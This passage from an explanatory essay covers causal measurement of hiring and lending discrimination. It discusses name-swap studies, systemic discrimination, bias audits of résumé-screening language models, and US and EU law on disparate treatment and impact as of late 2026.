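The indirect effect in the mortgage study is more robust. The increase from 11.4% to 17.5% is a risk ratio of about 1.5, which gives an E-value of about 2.4. Even the lower end of its interval gives an E-value of about 2.1. Moderate confounding is therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that a substantial part of the disparity passes through applicants' finances, although it could change the size of that part.

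E-values address only confounding, so they can't correct for credit scores that depend on the lender's decision or for the absence of people who never applied. Schuler and colleagues describe a broader approach called multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat the analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices. For the mortgage data, they could leave out the estimated credit scores or treat census tracts as mediators. If the direct effect stayed near 1.9 points in every version, those choices would be less of a concern, but no version would include the applicants and risk factors missing from the data.

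## Name-swap tests and the total effect they leave out

Unrecorded traits such as motivation can bias estimates from real applications. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the applicants. In a name-swap test, also called a correspondence study, they send real employers job applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests a particular race or sex. Any systematic difference in the replies is therefore an effect of the names.

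The best-known example is a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. As Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

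### What the swap holds fixed

A name-swap test measures a controlled direct effect, because it changes the name but keeps education, experience and everything else on the page the same. If researchers tested managers who follow the formula 50 + 3M − 2A, they would find the 2-point penalty but not the 12 points that pass through experience.

An employer can pass the name-swap test and still reject most women. Suppose a company interviews everyone with at least 8 years of experience and ignores names. Swapping the name never changes its decision. But if experience follows a bell curve within each sex, and 8 years is one standard deviation below the men's average and one above the women's, the company interviews 84% of the men and 16% of the women.

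The result can also depend on the qualifications the researchers invent, because a penalty can grow with experience, as it does under the formula 50 + 3M − 0.5AM.

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), three economists, propose a way to measure what name-swap tests leave out. Their paper, *Systemic Discrimination*, defines three terms:

- Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats members of two groups differently although everything else the decision-maker sees about them is the same.
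- Total discrimination is the difference in average treatment between members of two groups who started with the same qualification.
- Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that would remain if the decision-maker applied the same rule to both groups. It arises because direct discrimination in other decisions has changed what this decision-maker sees.

The total depends on what counts as the starting qualification. In an example from the paper, a nurse records each patient's medical history, and a doctor then decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. Three economists study the doctors' decisions:

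- The first assigns Black and white patients identical files, and finds that doctors are somewhat less likely to recommend screening for the white patients.
- The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories, and finds that doctors are slightly more likely to recommend screening for the white patients, because nurses describe their histories in more serious language.
- The third compares patients with the same true cancer status, and finds a much larger gap in white patients' favour, because Black patients less often know their family's medical history.

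The findings don't conflict because the studies use different starting qualifications. The first uses the file, the second the history and the third the disease.

Systemic discrimination can be narrower than the indirect effect. In the original hiring example, suppose again that rejections by past employers account for 3 of women's 4 missing years and career breaks account for 1. If the analysis covers past employers' decisions and those rejections were discriminatory, direct discrimination is 2 points and systemic discrimination is 9, for a total of 11. The other 3 points count only if the analysis also covers the decisions that led to career breaks. If the analysis covers only the current manager's decisions, the total is 2 points.

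### Two rounds of hiring

Bohren and colleagues ran two experiments that let earlier decisions affect later ones, a method they call an iterated audit. The figures here come from their October 2024 draft. The published article, *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), includes the same two experiments.

The first experiment sent fictitious applications to car-industry employers. Some applicants had no work experience and others had one previous job in the same industry. These are the callback rates:

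| Applicant's experience | White names | Black names | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

A name-swap test that used only experienced applicants would find the 4-point gap. But fewer Black applicants would have experience, because employers were much less likely to call them back for a first job. To estimate the consequences, the researchers counted local job openings and asked 107 hiring managers how often callbacks lead to offers. The managers' answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it.

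A simplified calculation with these figures shows how the gap builds up. Suppose everyone first applies for eight jobs, the median number of local openings, and each application succeeds or fails independently. About 70% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants then get a first job. When everyone applies for a second job, 19.7% of applications from White applicants and 12.7% of those from Black applicants lead to an offer, a gap of 7 points. If Black applicants had as much experience as White applicants, their rate would be 15.6%. The remaining gap of about 4 points is due to direct discrimination, and the other 3 points are due to systemic discrimination.

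Bohren and colleagues likewise find that, with a typical number of openings, the direct measure leaves out nearly half of the total. That share depends on the order of the steps, as in earlier decompositions. In the simplified calculation, equalising treatment before experience gives 5 direct points and 2 systemic points, because experience helps White applicants less.

The share also depends on the number of openings. Systemic discrimination is largest when that number is neither very low nor very high, because hardly anyone gains experience when there are very few openings and nearly everyone does when there are very many. The callback gaps come directly from the experiment, but the total also relies on the managers' estimates and a model of job search, so it is less certain.

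### Letters of recommendation

The second experiment tested whether recommendation letters pass on discrimination. The researchers gave a language model identical résumés with male or female names and asked it to write letters. The letters differed in how they described the candidates' leadership and independence, much as studies of real letters had found. The researchers then made three sets of applications:

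| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | The same as in A, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

They recruited 296 hiring managers who had filled science and technology jobs. Each manager rated how likely they would be to recommend each of four candidates for the next stage and gave the wage they would expect to pay each one.

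An ordinary name-swap test would compare A with B, where the direct differences were small and not statistically significant. The difference between B and C is systemic. Candidates in C scored lower than those in B by 27% of a standard deviation on hiring and 43% on wages. The total differences, between A and C, were 29% and 31%. The systemic difference in wages exceeds the total because the direct difference slightly favoured women.

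*How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in real letters for academic economists. Women received fewer letters that emphasised ability and more that emphasised hard work. Letters by human referees might still have a different effect.

An earlier working paper, *Systemic Discrimination* (2022, revised 2023), used the same three-set design for race and work history. Managers rated applications with Black names and the work history typical of Black applicants about 20% of a standard deviation lower than those with White names and the work history typical of White applicants. When the work histories matched, the difference was small and not significant. Telling the managers that discrimination had produced the gap in work histories didn't eliminate the disparity.

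### Language models that screen résumés

Language models can judge thousands of invented applicants cheaply, so researchers have run many name-swap tests on them. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. For each profile, the model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate for a phone screen.

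GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. Nine of the later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Most of the others favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku, by 5.8 points.

These averages hide many reversals. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, swapping the name changed the answer in 15% of pairs, sometimes in favour of the White name and sometimes in favour of the Black one. Some reversals may have nothing to do with race, since two White names might also get different answers.

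Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated each candidate's group outright instead of using names. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Among the 20 models trained to follow instructions, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than non-disabled ones. They also compared ten of these models with versions that lacked this training, and found that the training had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty.

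The effects also depended on the qualifications held fixed. Work experience helped women and Black candidates more than it helped others. When a profile left out work experience, the models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than the comparison groups. Black applicants to the car-industry employers also gained more from experience. In both cases, a test that uses only experienced candidates does not show the effect on candidates without experience.

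Other tests of language models have produced conflicting results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of software that matches résumés to jobs, in which White names did better in 85% of comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a name-swap study by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The choice between having the models rate or rank applicants affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

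The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both measure controlled direct effects, so they can't show whether a model would select women less often because real women have less experience.

### Letting the résumé vary with the group

Some audits change more than a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from 100 résumés matched to jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. Eighteen models judged the resulting 4,100 résumés, which included the 100 originals.

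The researchers asked some models to guess applicants' ethnicity and sex, and the guesses were usually right. When models compared each version with the original, the versions suggesting a Chinese man did best, with an average rank of 1.3 out of 8, and those suggesting an Indian man or woman did worst. Win rates for a model's most and least favoured groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average.

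This is a path-specific effect, carried by hobbies, languages and similar proxies while qualifications stay fixed. Because it isn't the total effect and the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, the gaps don't estimate how much discrimination real applicants face. Some details could be relevant to a job, as a robotics club might be for an engineer. But in a further test of four models, the Chinese version won most often even when only the stated language differed, and none of the jobs explicitly required a particular language.

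Yu, Park and Moon (2026) estimate the total effect in *PopResume*. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population data so that education, years of experience, state of residence and names varied by sex and race roughly as they do among real workers. Four language models and four models that also read images scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers split the total effect into a direct part, a part through education and experience, and a part through names and addresses. A name-swap test would detect only the influence of names.

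In 6 of the 120 combinations of occupation, résumé format, protected attribute and model, the direct and indirect effects were significant but opposite, and the total effect was indistinguishable from zero. In 53, both qualifications and proxies carried significant effects.

The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photo, and concluded that the models inferred sex or race from details such as names and education. But names and education are already among the mediators, so their influence should count as indirect. The researchers merged categories of some variables to make the estimates more stable. If they merged names, any information lost could appear as a direct effect. Adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. This increase is easier to explain because the photo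 shows the applicant's apparent sex and race and is not among the mediators.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, create two altered copies of each record in a table. One changes only the protected attribute. In the other, a language model also changes any features it predicts the attribute affects. The second copy is closer to what an auditor needs to measure a total effect, but the result depends on the language model's causal assumptions.

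Mediation analysis inside a neural network, as in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is used to answer a different question. Its mediators are the network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, rather than facts about applicants.

### Can race or sex change on its own?

Researchers often say a name-swap test isolates the effect of race. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that race can't vary while everything else stays the same. The philosopher Lily Hu develops this objection in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), an essay for the magazine Phenomenal World.

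Both start from the view that race is a social category made up of institutions, practices and expectations. Unequal access to schools and jobs is then part of what it means to be Black in the United States, not only a consequence of it. If so, a causal graph can't cleanly separate race from schooling and experience. Giving "Greg" and "Jamal" identical résumés removes some of the differences that make up race, so the remaining gap in callbacks is not the effect of race with everything else equal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument about sex. On their view, women's shorter experience in the hiring example could be part of what it means to be a woman in that labour market.

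A defender of the test could define race more narrowly, as skin colour or a kind of name. Hu replies that discrimination would then be only an irrational response to a superficial trait, and a test comparing "Katie" with "Claire" would be just as relevant. Researchers choose "Greg" and "Jamal" because of what those names mean in a society with a history of racial inequality.

Kohler-Hausmann's ideal experiment would instead cancel out the average differences that racial institutions have produced. Applied to sex in the hiring example, this could mean comparing a woman with 6 years of experience to a man with 10, the averages for their sexes, if discrimination accounts for the whole gap in experience. The original formula gives the woman 66 points and the man 80.

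One reply is that a name-swap test changes a signal of race, not anyone's actual race, and measures how the employer responds to what that signal suggests. Bohren and colleagues describe direct discrimination in hiring as an effect of the manager's perception of an applicant's race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how language models summarise résumés, similarly uses race and gender labels as shorthand for signals from names, not for applicants' true demographics. Researchers can swap names at random, so the effect of the signal is well defined regardless of what race itself is.

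This reply makes the experiment coherent but narrows its conclusion. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) points out that names can also suggest age, class and region, so a different reaction to Jamal may not be a reaction to race alone. The experiment also can't show why a response to these names is discrimination when a response to Katie or Claire might not be. Explaining that requires an account of what race means in the society concerned.

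A second reply is to include earlier decisions, as in the iterated audit. Each stage measures a response to perceived race or sex, and later stages include the effects of earlier ones. The researchers only have to show that employers' responses to a name affected who gained experience; they don't have to treat work experience as separate from race in any deeper sense. This answers much of the objection for the decisions they study, but it leaves out inequalities that arose elsewhere.

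The objection is more serious for the total effect of sex itself, which requires an estimate of how much experience a particular woman would have had as a man. Changing the name on her application doesn't provide that estimate. If her sex consists partly of the circumstances that shaped her career, it is unclear which of them the imagined man should share.

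## What an audit should measure and what the law asks

Judges can decide a discrimination case without settling what race or sex consists of. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment resembles a direct effect and disparate impact resembles a raw disparity, but neither match is exact.

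### Disparate treatment and the direct effect

In the hiring example, the 2-point penalty in the formula 50 + 3M − 2A is strong evidence of disparate treatment. The employer's motive hardly matters, because the formula itself treats women differently.

Motive matters more when a formula leaves out the protected attribute. A lender who wants to avoid Black borrowers could charge more in the postcodes where many of them live. Changing the race on an application would not change the price, so the direct effect is zero, but the lender is still discriminating on purpose. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's fair-lending rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group.

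A model retrained without race can learn the same surcharge from biased records without anyone intending it. The two formulas could be identical, so an auditor can't tell them apart by testing inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists developers' intentions among the things such tests can't reveal. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* notes that legal systems also consider what decision-makers knew, which no effect measures either.

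### Disparate impact and the raw disparity

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company's schooling and test requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees and weren't significantly related to job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a case:

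1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

In the first step, the relevant cause is the employer's practice, not the protected attribute. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, argue that a disparity due to a confounder should not count as discrimination, but Title VII makes no such exception. In the earlier example of religion and postcodes, religion has a spurious effect on the score and no causal one. The employer's use of postcodes still causes the gap between religious groups, because the gap would close if the employer stopped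 using them.

An auditor can measure the effect of a practice by changing it. Under the formula 50 + 3M − 2A, deleting the experience term would cut the gap from 14 points to 2, and deleting the sex term would cut it to 12.

The Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to show that the practice itself, and not "external factors", caused the impact. An employer could then argue that past employers caused women to have less experience. If courts accepted this argument, the doctrine would cover few indirect effects. Accepting it would also be hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because Duke Power hadn't caused the difference in schooling.

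An indirect effect isn't automatically unlawful because of the second step. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* warns that a company could claim business necessity for any feature that improves a model's predictions. That would excuse a feature that mainly stands in for race, so an auditor should also check how much the feature improves predictions of the real outcome among people of the same race.

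An employer can still be liable when the raw disparity is zero. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result didn't excuse a test that had screened out Black candidates at an earlier stage. When effects cancel, both groups could have claims. Under 50 + 3M + 12A, men could challenge the bonus as disparate treatment, and women could challenge the experience term if it screened them out before the bonus applied.

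### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law defines direct and indirect discrimination differently from causal analysis. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

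The legal and causal meanings of "direct" can differ, as they do for pregnancy. In a causal graph, pregnancy is a mediator between sex and a hiring decision, so the effect of sex through pregnancy is indirect. But in *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. An auditor in the EU should therefore treat a feature that is inseparable from the protected attribute as if it were the attribute.

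The EU's justification test is also stricter than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes for Title VII, under which a practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. An employer might meet that standard by showing that experience has some use in the job. Under the EU test, the employer would also have to show that a less harmful criterion would not work.

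Which attributes the law protects depends on the setting. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) summarises four EU directives. Race has the widest protection, covering work, education, healthcare, and goods and services. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. An auditor has to check which attributes are protected for the decision in question before choosing A.

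### The rules in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute, so federal agencies have changed their own rules and enforcement.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal funds. The CFPB followed with its lending rule, published on 22 April 2026. The previous version had allowed an "effects test" based on *Griggs*. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for one, because the Act refers to discrimination "on the basis of" an attribute and not to the effects of a practice. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on whether the Act provides for an effects test.

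The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued to overturn the rule on 29 October. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015 as allowing them.

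In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. In its view, disparate impact should lead to liability only when it suggests that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. According to Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion states the executive branch's view and doesn't bind the courts.

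The EEOC plans to rescind its 1978 guidelines on hiring procedures. It sent the proposal to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An official agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescinding the guidelines would not end employers' liability, which comes from Title VII itself. Workers can still sue, even if federal agencies are less likely to sue on their behalf.

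New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring a specific calculation. According to Cen and Alur, an independent auditor must test automated hiring tools for disparate impact before first use and every year after, and the employer must publish a summary. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

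If experience follows a bell curve within each sex, the formula 50 + 3M − 2A puts 88% of men and 12% of women above the median, a ratio of 0.14. Deleting the sex term raises the ratio only to 0.19. The ratio therefore includes the disparity that arises through experience, which a name-swap test would miss, but it doesn't show where the disparity comes from.

A ratio of selection rates also depends on the cutoff. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60, nearly all the men and 84% of the women pass, so the ratio is 0.84. With a cutoff of 80, half the men and 1% of the women pass, so the ratio is 0.02. The EEOC's guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The same formula would give a ratio above that threshold in the first case and far below it in the second, although the direct and total effects on the score haven't changed.

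The EU's AI Act classes hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them, but the Act doesn't prescribe a measure of bias. An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit-scoring systems, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The existing EU directives on discrimination apply in the meantime.

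| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate treatment | In force | No set quantity; a direct effect is evidence |
| Title VII, disparate impact | In force, but federal agencies are retreating from it | The disparity caused by a particular practice |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB rule excludes disparate impact; two lawsuits challenge it | No set quantity; intentional proxies count |
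| Fair Housing Act, disparate impact | Recognised by the Supreme Court | The disparity caused by a policy |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Ratios of selection or scoring rates |
| EU discrimination directives | In force | Less favourable treatment, or a group's particular disadvantage |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Begin in December 2027 for hiring and credit | No set quantity |

None of these rules requires a natural direct effect, a total effect or a SHAP value, but an auditor needs those quantities to explain a disparity and choose a remedy.

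### An audit sequence

The following sequence starts with the results that need the fewest assumptions.

1. State the question. "Do identical records get different scores?" calls for a direct effect, "Does the tool select fewer women?" for a raw disparity, and "How much lower do women score because they are women?" for a total effect. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption and the threshold determines how often the audit wrongly accuses a fair system. The auditor should fix both before seeing the results.

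2. Report the raw disparities. These include average scores, selection rates at the cutoff in use, and their margins of error. The auditor should also combine attributes. If a tool selects 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of white women and Black men, and the four groups are equally large, the rates by sex and by race are all 50%. Regoli and colleagues give a similar warning about age, where a comparison of everyone under 30 with everyone over 60 can hide a disadvantage for people aged 20 to 25.

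3. Query the direct effect. The auditor switches A in every record and reports the results for each subgroup as well as the average, since penalties and bonuses can cancel.

4. Find out which inputs differ between the groups and how much each adds to the gap. Comparing each feature's average SHAP value between the groups gives these amounts. It also helps to train a second model to predict A from all the inputs together, because several weak proxies can jointly reveal it.

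5. Estimate the total effect under a stated causal graph, and then the path-specific effects if the data include the variables on each path.

6. Judge each mediator. The first issue is whether the decision may use it at all, and the second is whether the model gives it too much weight. Binkyte and colleagues distinguish "explaining" variables, such as a relevant record of community service, from "proxy" variables, such as a home address. They treat a whole path as justified if at least one mediator on it is an explaining variable. This rule is too generous. If experience is an explaining variable, it would excuse the 9 points due to past employers' rejections, even if those employers discriminated.

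7. Vary the assumptions. The auditor should repeat the analysis with other plausible graphs, cutoffs and orders of decomposition, and without any variable that may depend on the decision, such as the credit scores that researchers estimated in the New York mortgage study. A finding that changes sign under a reasonable alternative is too fragile to support an accusation or an acquittal.

An auditor with little time or data can stop after the fourth step. The results would show whether there is a gap, whether the model responds to A directly, and which inputs account for the rest of the gap. They wouldn't show whether A causes the differences in those inputs.

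### Matching the remedy to the result

| Result | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|
| The score responds directly to A | Fit the model with A, then average A out |
| The gap comes through a feature that is irrelevant to the real outcome | Drop or replace the feature, then check whether others have taken over its role |
| A relevant feature has too much weight | Reduce the weight to match the feature's effect on the real outcome |
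| The records understate a feature for one group | Correct the records |
| The past decisions used for training were biased | Train on a better measure of the outcome |
| The gap comes through a justified mediator | Look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | Deal with each one separately |
| A cutoff turns a small difference into a large one | Move the cutoff, or gather more evidence on people close to it |
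| Few members of a group apply | Change recruitment, since retraining the model won't help |

Averaging A out, unlike dropping it, requires using A during training. The CFPB's commentary allows lenders' credit-scoring systems to use age under certain conditions and bars every other protected attribute "as a variable". It doesn't address whether a lender may use a barred attribute in training and then remove its influence.

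Reducing a feature's weight can both narrow the gap and improve accuracy. Suppose the employer adds a work-sample test, T, on which men and women do equally well. Its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and are unrelated to experience. Job performance rises by 2 points per year of experience and 1 point per point on the test, but the employer ranks applicants by 3M + T. The gap is 12 points, and 80% of men and 20% of women score above the median. Ranking by 2M + T predicts performance better and reduces the gap to 8 points, and 76% of men and 24% of women then score above the median. If experience were the only input, changing its weight wouldn't change anyone's rank.

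An employer could also close the gap by adding points to women's scores, but in the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. Adding years to women's recorded experience to make up for past discrimination may also be risky, since the correction depends openly on sex. A test that measures the relevant skill directly would avoid this problem.

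Forcing a model to produce equal outcomes without using A can harm individuals. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* cites a concern that such a model could penalise women who have short hair or programming skills, because those features are more common among men. The model would reduce the average gap by lowering the scores of people with such features, including some women.

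A developer can search for a less discriminatory model by training many versions with different features, weights and settings, discarding those that are noticeably less accurate, and comparing the gaps in the rest. The comparison needs fresh data, because the smallest gap among hundreds of models may be partly due to luck. The third step of a Title VII case gives employers a reason to do this search before a plaintiff does.

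Under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which makes the search legally riskier. The opinion relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. But the majority in *Ricci* also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Employers are therefore legally safer comparing models before using one than throwing out results afterwards.

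### Missing data, limited access and disputed graphs

Many organisations don't know their applicants' race or religion. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking for such information, though they may collect it to test themselves. In the EU, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Regoli and colleagues note that people may still be reluctant to provide such data.

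US data on workforce demographics may become scarcer. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to stop requiring employers to report these data, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. New York City's hiring law takes its race and sex categories from the employers' reports, so the city may have to define its own.

Auditors sometimes guess the missing attribute from names or addresses. Random mistakes in these guesses make the gap look smaller. If the guesses are wrong for 10% of men and 10% of women in the hiring example, the group labelled as men averages 78.6 points and the group labelled as women averages 67.4, so the gap appears to be 11.2 points instead of 14. Mistakes related to the score could bias the estimate in either direction. The guesses should therefore not be used in individual decisions, and the auditor should check them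 against a sample of people who stated their own race or sex.

Combining several attributes also splits the data into many small subgroups, whose selection rates are hard to estimate precisely. If a tool selects 20% of a subgroup of 50 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. An auditor can pool several years of data, but finding no disparity in a small subgroup is weak evidence of equal treatment.

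Cen and Alur argue that auditors must at least be able to submit inputs to a model and see the outputs. This access lets them test hypothetical applicants before anyone uses the system, and any difference they find is clearly due to the system. It also protects the developer's code and data. But an auditor can't measure the raw disparity or the total effect from queries alone, and so also needs real applicants' records, including their protected attributes.

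Some auditors can't submit queries and have only a finished ranking and the candidates' features. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for them that uses two tests. The first checks whether the ranking is related to A. The second removes whatever the job-relevant features explain and checks whether a relationship remains. If neither test finds a relationship, the ranking passes. A relationship that disappears in the second test suggests indirect influence, and one that remains suggests direct influence.

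The two tests together can detect the bonus in 50 + 3M + 12A, which a comparison of the groups' scores would miss. But they share the weaknesses of other estimates from records. In the earlier example where drive wasn't recorded, the second test would miss the managers' 2-point penalty. The method also can't distinguish an indirect effect from a spurious one without a causal graph.

Litigants often have even less access. Binkyte and colleagues describe *Pickett*, a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software, in which experts estimated that reverse engineering the program would take up to eight and a half years. They report that the court instead turned to general expert evidence on whether the software worked well. Such evidence is a poor substitute in a discrimination case because a system can be accurate overall and still treat one group worse.

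The causal graph can be as contentious as access. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that an algorithm propose a graph from the data, and that experts then correct it and classify each mediator as explaining or proxy. Experts can judge whether career breaks reduce experience, but they have no special authority to decide whether an employer may hold those breaks against women, which is a question for legislators, courts or the people affected. An employer who chooses both the graph and the classification could also make most of a disparity look justified by classifying every mediator as explaining.

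One solution is to divide the burden of proof as Title VII does. The worker or regulator would show the disparity and the practice that produces it, which requires no graph of how A affects people's lives. The employer would then need evidence about the real outcome to support any claim that a mediator is job-related. Either side could propose a different graph but would have to defend its arrows. If the data can't settle the dispute, the auditor should publish the results under both graphs.
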